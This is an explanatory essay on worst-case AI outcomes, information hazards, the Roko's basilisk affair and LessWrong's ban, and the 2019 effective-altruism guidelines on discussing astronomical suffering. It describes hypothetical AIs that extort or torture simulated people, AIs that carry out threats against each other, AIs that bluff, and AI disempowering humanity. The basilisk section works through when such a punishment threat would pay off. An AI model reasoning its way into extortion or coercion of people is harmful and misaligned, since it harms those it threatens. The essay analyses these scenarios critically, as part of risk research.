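# Information Hazards, Distress and Discussion Norms Around Worst-Case AI Outcomes

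## Outcomes worse than extinction and information that can harm

Most writing about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether it will kill everyone. A smaller literature covers worse outcomes, in which great numbers of beings would go on living in severe suffering. The communities that did much of the early thinking about AI risk have often been reluctant to discuss these outcomes in public. Some members feared that readers might find the subject unbearable. Others feared that discussion would give ideas to people inclined to make threats, or would push somebody towards violence. These may be good reasons for caution, but avoiding a subject can also lead people to misjudge it, and the field may have given these outcomes the wrong weight relative to extinction as a result.

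LessWrong, the best known of these communities, is a web forum about reasoning and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. MIRI's public message is mostly about death, as in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Effective altruism, which shares many members with LessWrong, is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

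### Extinction, s-risk and hyperexistential risk

An extinction risk is a risk that no humans will be left. The usual AI scenario is loss of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes AI systems disempowering humanity while pursuing goals that people do not share, after which humanity probably dies out. The paper presents this as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

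Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, introduced suffering risks, or s-risks, to an effective altruism conference by plotting harms on two axes: scope, meaning how many individuals a harm affects, and severity, meaning how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Extinction affects every later generation and removes everything they might have valued. An s-risk is greater in both scope and severity. Daniel defined it as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, instead uses the scale of the long-term future as the benchmark. The choice can matter because, if the future is large enough, an event could involve more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be a small part of what is to come.

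In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) applied his term "hyperexistential risk" to any AI whose outcome is worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips, the stock example of something worthless.

S-risks and hyperexistential risks overlap heavily, but an outcome can be one without being the other. Daniel imagined a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. That would be an s-risk, but anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering would prefer it to extinction, and so would not call it hyperexistential. Conversely, if an AI kept a small group of survivors alive in misery for some decades, their fate would be worse than a quick death, but it would add too little to the suffering in Earth's history to count as an s-risk. "Worst-case outcome" is a plainer name for Yudkowsky's concept, an outcome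 of advanced AI that is worse than everyone dying quickly.

The LessWrong essay *Varieties of doom* argues that "doom", in everyday talk about AI, covers death as well as milder and worse outcomes, which makes people seem to agree more than they do. If a researcher gives a 20% chance of doom, readers therefore can't tell how much of that 20% is the chance of death.

### How vast suffering could come about

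Daniel thought that few agents would aim at suffering for its own sake, but that outcomes worse than extinction could happen without anyone wanting them, because evil intent accounts for only a small part of the danger.

The first way an AI could cause mass suffering is as a side effect. It might run its factories and research with enormous numbers of software workers that can feel, without anyone intending to hurt them or checking whether they suffer. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, where owners tolerated suffering because they gave the victims no moral weight. The scenario assumes that digital minds can suffer and that workers that don't suffer would take more resources to build. Both assumptions are contested, and if the second is false, the scenario is much less likely.

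Scenarios involving cruelty by those in power require less speculation about minds. A vengeful dictator could use advanced technology to make a regime permanent and its punishments endless. DiGiovanni cites psychological research in which sadism tends to occur with a talent for manipulation, which suggests that people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power.

The remaining route is conflict, as when two powerful AI systems want the same resources. One threatens to harm beings that the other was built to protect, the other refuses to give way, and the first carries out the threat so that its next threat will be credible. Neither valued the suffering in itself, and both would have done better to reach a deal.

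Writers disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Yudkowsky regards hyperexistential catastrophes as narrow targets, because a powerful AI pursuing most simple goals would just kill us, and only a system that picks out very bad states of the world could do worse. That reasoning fits cruelty and threats, which require someone to aim at suffering, better than it fits side effects, since the software workers suffer whether or not anyone has a concept of their suffering. Daniel judged s-risks not much less likely than extinction from AI, while DiGiovanni, who also favours work on them, thinks the worst ones are much less likely than extinction.

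People who agree on how likely these outcomes are can still disagree about which to prioritize. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, much higher priority than other goals. Some versions hold that a great deal of happiness can make up for an increase in suffering, though the strictest hold that no amount can. Someone with such a view will want more spent on reducing s-risks than a classical utilitarian with the same forecast, who may give more weight to the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

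### Information hazards

The vocabulary for describing how discussion can cause harm comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. Many cite Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it, as the classic example. If the argument is unsound, it falls outside the definition, even if the fear it causes is real. The definition also refers to risk, and Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* points out that information can therefore be a hazard even if no harm ever follows. It suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect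 harm, since otherwise "information hazard" would apply to all of biology.

Bostrom catalogued about thirty types of information hazard, a few of which are relevant to worst-case outcomes. A psychological reaction hazard is information that lowers the well-being of the person who receives it. Bostrom's example is a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her of his death arrives late, she dies in peace. Bostrom also described an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid description can set off mental states that the same facts in dry prose would not.

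An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without detailed instructions. For example, once physicists understood that fission could power a bomb, a capable team could work out the rest. If the person who picks up the idea is hostile, Bostrom also calls it an enemy hazard. With worst-case AI outcomes, the worry is that a would-be extortionist learns which threats would be most effective.

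Attention hazards arise when the idea is already public. An adversary must search among many options for doing harm, and public alarm about one of them shortens the search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

The fear of violence falls under what Bostrom called ideological hazard, in which a true claim combines with false or incomplete beliefs and leads someone to act badly. For example, a reader might accept that AI could cause terrible suffering and wrongly conclude that attacking a laboratory would prevent it.

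### Warnings, secrecy and restraint

People often use "infohazard" for all these dangers, and Yudkowsky objected to that in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022). Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word for information about which the hearer would say "Don't tell me that," as a reader halfway through a novel would say about the ending. Hardly anyone would say it about the genetic sequence of smallpox, which does its reader no harm, though society would be safer if nobody had it. Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind of information. A commenter replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in the broader sense, and usage remains mixed.

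Distress and misuse call for different remedies. When the danger is distress, the reader is the one at risk and can decide whether to take it. Warnings, plain prose and someone to talk to all leave that decision with the reader. Misuse can harm other people whatever the reader consents to, so a content warning on a weapon design protects nobody, and only limits on who learns the idea will help. Forbidding discussion of an idea that is only upsetting protects some readers, but it also isolates those who have already come across it and would like to hear why others are not afraid.

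None of the remedies works as well as its supporters hope. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the experiments on content warnings and found that warnings did not soften people's reactions to negative material and reliably raised their emotional response while they waited for it. Warnings also did not clearly help people avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to view it. These results may not carry over to dread of a possible future, since the experiments concern material that may remind people of bad experiences in their past, but a warning alone still seems to offer little protection.

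Bostrom recognised that secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a late attempt is especially risky, because the public dispute over release draws attention to the information. Hiding an easy idea gains little against a few highly capable adversaries, who will probably find it themselves, but it can achieve more against many unskilled ones, who might never find it without help. By that reasoning, silence would hinder an unskilled human extortionist more than a superintelligent one.

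Attention hazards call for limiting publicity rather than for secrecy, since the idea is already public. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) leaves citations out of a paragraph on dangerous research because each link to a public hazard makes it a little easier to find. Ideological hazards may instead call for sharing more information. Bostrom observed that their danger sometimes lies in partial information, and that the cure may be to supply more.

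### What it would take to show distortion

Well-meant restraint can mislead the people who practise it. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, describe how. If researchers withhold evidence on one side of a question, even out of concern for others, the published record can point firmly to the wrong answer, and the apparent consensus then discourages further dissent. Whether something similar happened with worst-case AI outcomes is a harder matter. The claim that discussion norms distorted the field's judgment combines three claims, and it fails if any one of them does:

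1. People with something to say about these outcomes held back.
2. The norms were the reason.
3. The field's estimates or spending differ from what open discussion would have produced.

Moderators' decisions and written rules, such as the 2019 guidelines on discussing astronomical suffering, can show that a norm existed and what it required, but not how many people complied. Measuring compliance requires asking people in private what they believe and what they would say aloud, as *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) did. Of the 4,603 professors invited, 470 gave at least some answers about ten controversial conclusions. For nine of the ten, professors who were more confident that the conclusion was true were more reluctant to share their views on it in a professional setting, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. Anyone judging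 opinion by what people said at conferences would therefore have undercounted the believers. The survey had a low response rate and does not show whether the believers were right, but its design would carry over directly to AI researchers and s-risks.

Finding that researchers rarely discuss s-risks would not show why. They might think s-risks are improbable, that nothing useful can be done about them, or that extinction is morally worse. They might also worry about their reputations. Bostrom noted that serious academics may avoid topics that attract cranks, and suffering on a cosmic scale is an obvious example. Some people may find the subject too painful, so first-person accounts of distress can point to a cause of silence other than a norm against discussion. Separating these explanations requires comparing the same community before and after a rule, or similar communities with and without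 one. Experiments are better still because they can isolate the effect of the topic. Clark and colleagues cite a study in which ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities.

Most of the evidence on distress shows whether the fear behind a norm was well founded. So do theoretical arguments about extortion and experiments that train AI models on text about badly behaved AI, since both address whether discussion could make bad outcomes more likely. Whether the norm distorts judgment is a separate question, because a norm based on a sound fear can still distort judgment, while one based on a groundless fear can have no effect if people ignore it or talk freely in private. Private talk matters a good deal here because the people who set research budgets may have heard arguments that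 never appeared in public.

Estimates and budgets can show that the field gives s-risks less attention than extinction, and signs of this are easy to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, defines s-risks in a passage marked as an optional note. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists four core risks to avoid, and vast suffering has no entry of its own. But the same gap would also appear if researchers had talked openly and concluded that extinction was the more pressing problem. To attribute the gap to discussion norms, we would need to know what researchers would have concluded without them.

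Open discussion of s-risks might have raised the field's estimates of the danger, or it might have exposed weak scenarios and lowered them. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in biology where further testing showed a danger to be smaller than first reported. In 2013 researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which reduced the number of people able to check the claim. When other laboratories obtained strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

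## Case history: Roko's basilisk and the LessWrong ban, 2010 to 2015

The best-known attempt to keep a worst-case AI outcome out of public discussion began in July 2010. A LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might torture people who had known it could exist and had not done enough to bring it about. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from the site for more than five years. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger.

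### The argument

In 2010 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, existed to make sure that the first superintelligent AI would be a good one. Yudkowsky's proposed goal for it was humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko, a prolific LessWrong writer and an intern at the institute, thought this goal had a flaw. The fullest account of the post comes from *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, whose editors are openly hostile to LessWrong. The reasoning went roughly like this:

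1. Suppose people build such an AI and it goes well. It could save many of the 150,000 or so people who die every day, so each day of delay is very costly by its own values.
2. The AI would therefore prefer that people in its past had done more to bring it about, for example by giving more money to reduce existential risks.
3. It can't reach into the past. But if those people could predict that it would punish anyone who held back, the prediction alone would push them to give more.
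4. So the AI may have bound itself in advance to punish potential donors who knew about the risks and gave less than all of their disposable income.
5. The threat only works on people who foresee it. Someone who has never thought about the subject has nothing to fear, and someone who has followed the reasoning this far is the most exposed.

Many of the donors would be dead by the time the AI existed, so it would have to punish simulated copies of them. The argument therefore also depends on readers caring about a copy's pain as if it were their own.

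Roko called the punishment unjust, but thought it was the kind of injustice a utilitarian machine would commit. According to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. When one commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than more donations, Roko agreed and sided with the mob.

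Roko meant his argument as a reason not to build the AI, but many later accounts treat it as a reason to help build it. Business Insider took the moral to be that people had better help the robots, and RationalWiki likened the argument to Pascal's wager, as a reason to give money. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post from 2015, attributes the mistake to confusing a conditional with an argument. "If we build this AI, it will torture people who don't donate" could be a reason to donate or a reason not to build the AI. The mistake is a little more understandable because Roko's post also suggested a way for worried donors to satisfy the AI, although it asked them to spend so little that it was not much of a fundraising appeal. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to AI research, on the theory that they would win in some branch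 of a quantum universe.

### Why the threat fails, and what reopens the question

Other LessWrong users mostly rejected the argument at the time. Some made-up numbers illustrate their main objection. Suppose the AI values a world in which Alice, a potential donor, helped at 100, because the AI arrived sooner, and a world in which she didn't at 90. Punishing her would use up resources that the AI values at 1.

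Alice doesn't help, and the AI is eventually built anyway. It can punish her and end up with 89, or leave her alone and keep 90. It can't get 100, because Alice has already made her decision. So it leaves her alone, and since Alice can work this out in advance, the threat gives her no reason to help.

This reasoning follows causal decision theory, the most popular theory among academics who study rational choice, which judges an act by what it causes. But the theory gives an awkward answer in another problem, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Suppose Alice plays against an exact copy of herself. The copy will do whatever she does, so she gets $10 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects. Under causal decision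 theory, she should still defect, because her choice doesn't cause the copy's.

Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which an agent cooperates in this case, and the cryptographer Wei Dai developed a related one called updateless decision theory. In the most popular version of Dai's theory, an agent follows the policy (a complete plan of what to do in every situation) that would have been best to have, rather than choosing the act that is best now.

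That change brings the basilisk back, because an AI that can keep a promise when it no longer benefits from doing so can also carry out a threat in the same situation. An AI that chooses between policies can compare "punish people who don't help" with "never punish", and take into account how Alice would have responded to each. If she can read its source code and gives in to threats, the first policy makes her help, and the AI gets its 100 without punishing anyone.

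With the same numbers, the AI's results depend on what kind of person Alice is:

| Alice | AI's policy is to punish | AI's policy is never to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the AI's real policy and gives in to threats | 100 | 90 |
| Knows the AI's real policy and ignores threats | 89 | 90 |
| Can't tell what the policy is, and helps out of fear | 100 | 100 |
| Can't tell what the policy is, and doesn't help | 89 | 90 |

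Only in the first row does the AI gain from a real policy of punishment. More generally, let G be what the AI gains from Alice's help and c the cost of punishing her. Let h₁ be the chance that she helps if the AI really would punish her, and h₀ the chance that she helps if it wouldn't. Punishment is the better policy only if

G × (h₁ − h₀) > c × (1 − h₁).

If the AI gains 10 when Alice helps and loses 1 when it punishes her, and she would never help without a threat, h₁ only has to be above 1 in 11 for the threat to benefit the AI. The threshold would be even lower for a superintelligence that could punish a simulated person using almost no resources, so the AI's loss from punishing her is not much of an objection to the argument. The argument's weak point is h₁ − h₀, which measures how far Alice's choice depends on what the AI would really do rather than on what she imagines it would do.

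For a human, that term is probably close to zero. Alice would need detailed and reliable knowledge of how a machine that doesn't exist yet will make decisions. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had the knowledge to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

The AI also has good reason to bluff. If Alice can't distinguish a real threat from an empty one, h₁ and h₀ are equal. The AI then does best if she keeps believing in the punishment and it avoids the effort of carrying it out. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code might solve this problem, but doing so would take effort, and it is hard to see why a victim would make that effort.

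The second row covers people who ignore threats. For them h₁ is no higher than h₀, so the punishing policy only loses. Yudkowsky has illustrated this kind of resistance with a game in which two people split $10. If one player thinks $5 is fair and the other demands $6, the sensible response is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share.

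An older objection comes from philosophers' criticism of Pascal's wager, which is that there are too many possible gods. If one imaginary AI would punish people for not helping, another might punish them for helping, and nobody has reason to think the first is much more likely. Yudkowsky raised this in the original discussion, and Roko made the same comparison in 2020. A further objection is that the AI in Roko's post is meant to carry out humanity's considered wishes, which presumably don't include torturing its supporters. Yudkowsky put the chance of that at about zero.

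None of this proves that every version fails. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has shown formally that an agent following a theory like Dai's would give in to blackmail, but nobody has fully worked out a blackmail-proof theory. Yudkowsky relied on that gap to defend the ban.

### Deletion and ban

Yudkowsky replied on the thread, partly in capitals, and called Roko an idiot. He argued that a distant superintelligence has a motive to blackmail only people who imagine its reasoning in sufficient detail, so people should not do that and should ignore any such threat they come across. He said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't give people "horrible nightmares" or give superintelligences a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary details, and he wasn't sure he knew them either.

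The second reason matches a category in the 2009 draft of *Information Hazards*. Bostrom pointed out that blackmail can't take place unless the target knows about the threat. He called this a commitment hazard, in which learning something weakens a person's ability to hold firm. Unusually, secrecy would directly protect the potential victim in this case, but only if the victim hadn't already heard about the threat.

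According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky removed the post and the whole discussion within four hours. Roko left LessWrong and deleted everything else posted there under that name, then returned briefly some months later to express regret at having ever come across the ideas behind the post.

One user fought the ban with a threat. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user recalled promising to raise existential risk by 0.0001% each time someone censored a post or comment on LessWrong, and reported having just done so, 20 minutes after a deletion. According to RationalWiki, the method was to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky didn't give in, which was the policy the reply to Roko had recommended. That policy removes the incentive to make threats, but it doesn't stop someone who has already made one and intends to carry it out.

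A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that the idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for everyone's sanity, and that people on LessWrong really believed this. The paragraph grew into a separate article. LessWrong users couldn't correct the article on their own site, so for several years RationalWiki remained the main source on what Roko had argued and who had believed it.

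In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote moderation rules for the site, which he introduced in *Meta deletion policy* as an attempt to codify the informal ones already in use. As one user pointed out, the clause on information hazards expressly excluded mental health reasons, so it would not have covered the first reason given for the 2010 ban, which was preventing nightmares. Another clause let moderators delete threads on any topic they had asked people to stop discussing, which could include the basilisk.

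The rules also gave an example of harm by repetition. A Pokémon episode with flashing lights had sent 685 Japanese children to hospital, and according to the rules, most of them had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Users doubted this, and one quoted an account in which 618 children had already gone to hospital by 7:30 that evening, before several stations replayed the sequence on the news and more children fell ill. So repetition may have done some harm, but far less than the rules implied.

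About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread for free discussion of the basilisk. By then no one could contain the topic. A MetaFilter thread of June 2014, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), opened with a passage that also appears in RationalWiki's article. In July, Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which described LessWrong users as freaked out. Later that year the webcomic xkcd made a joke about the basilisk. In *Todays xkcd*, the LessWrong thread about the comic, one user complained that Yudkowsky had removed a number of people from the site's Facebook group without warning, and that several of them, including this user, had taken part in threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that the purge was aimed at stupid comments in general, of which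 mockery about the basilisk was only one kind.

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and put up a wiki page explaining the argument and its history. Moderators kept the right to delete especially poor discussions of it.

### Yudkowsky's explanation

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit after the ban had become notorious. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article that treats the affair as a kind of implicit religion, dates one of the Reddit comments to 4 August 2014, shortly after the Slate piece. Yudkowsky said that Roko's scenario had never seemed correct, but that there was a worry some unknown variant of it might work. Since no variant could do readers any good, Yudkowsky considered even a small chance of harm reason enough to delete the post. Yudkowsky also said the anger was at Roko for putting the idea on the public internet despite thinking it might lead to people's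 torture.

This account came four years later, from someone with a reputation to protect, but the 2010 messages mostly support it. In the deletion notice, Yudkowsky hoped that all the issues in the post were false, and in his angry reply he admitted he was unsure whether anyone knew enough to be in danger. Someone who firmly believed in the basilisk would not have written this way. But he also wrote in the reply that people have to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and readers could reasonably take this as an endorsement. Yudkowsky has since called the shouting foolish and the removal of the post a huge mistake.

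The weakest part of the defence is the claim that discussion could do nobody any good. Roko had pointed to a possible flaw in the goal the institute hoped to give a superintelligence, which its staff would presumably want to know about. People who were already frightened could also have benefited from the replies. RationalWiki's editors report that the deleted threads were full of counterarguments, and that after their site mentioned the basilisk, distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help. The editors were critical of LessWrong, but it is plausible that people with nowhere else to ask would write to the one site discussing the subject.

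Yudkowsky also held that experts on information hazards should never discuss them in public, even to explain why a proposed one fails, in case someone finds a way to make it work. Under such a rule, outsiders can't tell a refuted idea from one that might still be dangerous, because experts would say nothing about either. In that silence, RationalWiki and Slate guessed that LessWrong users believed in the basilisk.

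### From nightmares to nervous breakdowns

Roko's post described one case of distress, in which someone at the institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about this kind of punishment to the point of having terrible nightmares. That person must have encountered the idea before Roko published it, so the case shows that the idea could frighten someone, but not how the post affected its readers.

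Yudkowsky went further in his deletion notice, writing that the original version had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The notice didn't give the number of readers affected or describe the damage.

Claims of nervous breakdowns came later. The Observer, a newspaper, repeated a rumour that LessWrong had removed the discussion after a reader had one. By 2021, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong said that Yudkowsky had stated that the post caused nervous breakdowns in readers, but none of the three sources it cited for this contained such a statement. Yudkowsky's phrase "psychological damage" could include a breakdown, but nobody seems to have documented one from that time. RationalWiki also describes some readers as severely distressed, which is credible given the emails but doesn't show how common such reactions were. A 2016 survey of LessWrong users asked about anxiety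 over the basilisk, but its respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent users in general.

### Did the ban backfire?

Nearly everyone who has written about the episode thinks that the ban spread the idea it was meant to contain, which is known as the Streisand effect. Bostrom had warned in the 2009 draft, the year before Roko's post, that "Clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire." His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also suggested that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist.

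The best evidence that this happened to the basilisk is that later discussion, according to the Alignment Forum, focused on how the moderators had reacted and paid little attention to the merits of Roko's reasoning. Without the ban, Slate would have had much less of a story. RationalWiki concedes that LessWrong users had posted plenty of other silly extrapolations from the site's favourite ideas, and that other users voted most of them down and ignored them. Roko's post was dense and full of jargon, and could easily have been treated the same way.

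But the basilisk might have spread without Yudkowsky's help, because it is a short horror story in which the listener becomes the next victim, and people enjoy passing those on. A LessWrong user gave it its present name in early 2011, and by RationalWiki's account searches for the name only increased in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. The delay is consistent with the ban having encouraged a slow spread through RationalWiki, but also with growing public interest in AI. Nobody counted how many people had heard of the argument before and after the ban, and a user in the xkcd thread was guessing when they wrote that it had reached "probably a hundred more people" as a result.

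It also isn't clear which of Yudkowsky's actions to blame. He replied furiously in public, deleted the post, and then banned the topic for five years, and any one of these might have attracted attention on its own. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* criticises them separately. Scolding Roko on a public thread was the wrong response if there was a real chance that someone could repair the argument, and if there wasn't, the long ban achieved nothing that could justify the harm it did.

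Whether the ban failed also depends on which aim we consider. It did badly at keeping the idea quiet, and it probably made things worse for readers who were already worried. But Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from modelling a blackmailer in detail, and most of those who later heard of the basilisk got a joke or a garbled summary. Neither would give a superintelligence much basis for blackmail. If detailed thought about the blackmailer was ever dangerous, which seems unlikely, the ban may not have led to much more of it.

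One commenter on the 2015 post argued more generally that the known failures of censorship tell us little about how often it fails, because people rarely hear about it when it works. Suppose moderators suppress 100 ideas. Ten attempts backfire and become widely known, while the other 90 succeed and only one of those comes to light. Ten of the 11 known cases are then failures, although the true failure rate is 10%.

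Quiet removal certainly happens. The same commenter described a Reddit technology forum where a bot deleted every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. The commenter also linked to a user who had kept posting for three years without realising that nobody else could see the posts. Another commenter doubted that hiding posts this way would work on active users, who would notice that they had stopped getting replies. These cases don't show how often quiet removal goes unnoticed, since even the Tesla bot is known only because somebody eventually caught it.

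This is a good objection to the claim that suppression usually backfires, but it is a much weaker defense of Yudkowsky's ban, which wasn't quiet. The founder of a well-known site shouted at a popular contributor about a post that people had already read, deleted it, and kept deleting references to it for years. We would judge the likely outcome of such a ban by comparing it with other loud, late bans, like the one on *Spycatcher*, because the successes hidden in moderators' logs would mostly be of a different kind.

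### What one case can show

This one failure is enough to show that banning a subject doesn't reliably stop people from hearing about it. It also shows how a ban can mislead outsiders about what a community believes, because the people who could correct the record aren't allowed to. The effect has lasted. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* brought the basilisk into celebrity news. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the basilisk a "belief" and holds it against the book that Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, where the basilisk was first posted.

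We can't infer from one case how often bans of this kind fail, or what would have happened to Roko's post if everyone had left it alone. The Alignment Forum also describes the basilisk as an isolated and unusual incident. The ban covered one speculative argument about blackmail, and people could still discuss side effects, dictators and other ways AI might cause vast suffering. Someone might still have taken the ban as a warning to avoid the whole area, but we would need evidence about researchers' choices to know whether anyone did.

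Comparisons would give better evidence about bans. In the discussion of the 2012 rules, the owner of a long-running mailing list said that it had hardly any moderation in its first decade or so and that nothing particularly bad happened. That is only one more case, and the list may have attracted calmer people. Moderators know what they have deleted, so if several forums opened their logs, researchers could compare ideas that were removed quietly, ideas that were removed with a public scolding, and similar ideas that were left up, and see which ones people were still discussing a few years later.

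## Written rules: the 2019 guidelines on discussing astronomical suffering

Two sets of guidelines from 2019 were much broader than LessWrong's ban, which covered one argument on one website. They addressed how people in effective altruism should write about the long-term future and whether it will be good. One set was for writers who prioritize preventing suffering, and the other was for writers who mainly want humanity to survive.

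### Two documents, shared privately

The first set of guidelines came from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), then a Berlin charity that worked to reduce suffering, and its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) addressed *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* to people who write about future suffering. They drafted the text in March 2019 and were still revising it in September.

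Nick Beckstead wrote the second set of guidelines in response. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and his doctoral thesis had defended the overwhelming importance of the far future. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) called for organisations that write about extinction to pay more attention to the concerns of people with suffering-focused views. Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours endorsed the text, as did Nick Bostrom, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman.

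Neither document was public at first. Beckstead's went to staff at the endorsing organisations and a handful of other writers, and he said he did not intend it for publication. The foundation sent its guidelines to the most active writers on the subject. Both Beckstead and the foundation asked readers to get permission before sharing the documents.

### Three beliefs in combination

Vollmer and colleagues feared what someone might do who held three beliefs at once:

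1. **Negative future.** On its present course, civilization will probably produce more disvalue than value.
2. **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** People should always maximize expected value as they themselves see it, even against common-sense rules of thumb and the views of most other people, effective altruists included.
3. **Taking ideas seriously.** It is good to take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

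Someone who accepts all three might conclude that human extinction would be an improvement and try to bring it about. The foundation thought the combination made harmful action much more likely, though not automatic. It already argued against the second belief and did not want to discourage the third, which it considered a core idea of effective altruism. Its own work could spread the first, so it decided to promote that belief less.

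If 200 people in an audience of 10,000 hold the second and third beliefs, and 5% of those 200 expect a bad future, there are 10 people to worry about. An essay that raises that share to 20% increases the number to 40. Arguing against unilateralism can reduce the danger, since halving the 200 also halves the number of people to worry about. It is also a better belief to argue against because the foundation was confident that unilateralism was a mistake, while the first belief, that the future will be bad, might be true.

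The first belief depends on moral views as well as forecasts, since the strictest suffering-focused views can count even a mostly happy future as bad. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers working to reduce suffering expected a very positive future on empirical grounds, and that the best case for their work rested on strong moral assumptions or on how few people were doing it. Asking writers not to promote the first belief therefore also discouraged some of them from explaining what their ethics implied.

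The authors gave several reasons for caution. Violence and sabotage violate people's rights. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and might well increase suffering. If the foundation's community were mistrusted, it would probably be shut out of the most valuable networks and work on AI alignment, and might become "a despised group". They also expected good relations with the rest of the movement to bring joint retreats with leading AI researchers, advice from senior people and better access to large donors.

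The 2019 guidelines asked writers to limit graphic descriptions of suffering because these might lead to rash decisions or make bad outcomes seem likelier than they are. None of the guidelines' reasons concerned readers' distress or acausal extortion, the supposed threats between parties who can't communicate that had worried Yudkowsky. The guidelines used reasoning about such parties only to argue for being nice. On this view, in a large enough universe, people who cooperate with other value systems make it more likely that distant agents who think similarly will do the same.

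The violence was also hypothetical. The authors wrote that they knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression.

### What the foundation asked of writers

The guidelines applied to every form of public communication, from social media and meetups to scholarly publications. They made four recommendations.

The first was to minimize the chance that a reader would come away contemplating extinction. Writers were to imagine their least sophisticated reader and how their argument might sound after several people had garbled it. If a text centred on the idea that destroying the world might be good, the guidelines encouraged its writer to reconsider publishing it. More generally, they recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Writers could still share riskier material with researchers in private documents. According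 to the guidelines, this kept many of the benefits, and the foundation had already raised awareness of s-risks that way.

Second, under the guidelines, anyone determined to discuss the fundamental questions should do so in a balanced way, going "beyond academic norms" to include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views and, where appropriate, mentioning how widely effective altruists accept them. The suggested reading included Beckstead's thesis and work by Shulman and Bostrom.

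The third recommendation was to promote cooperation and compromise, for instance by citing work on moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less. The last was to describe suffering vividly only where this was essential to the point, and to put such descriptions in context.

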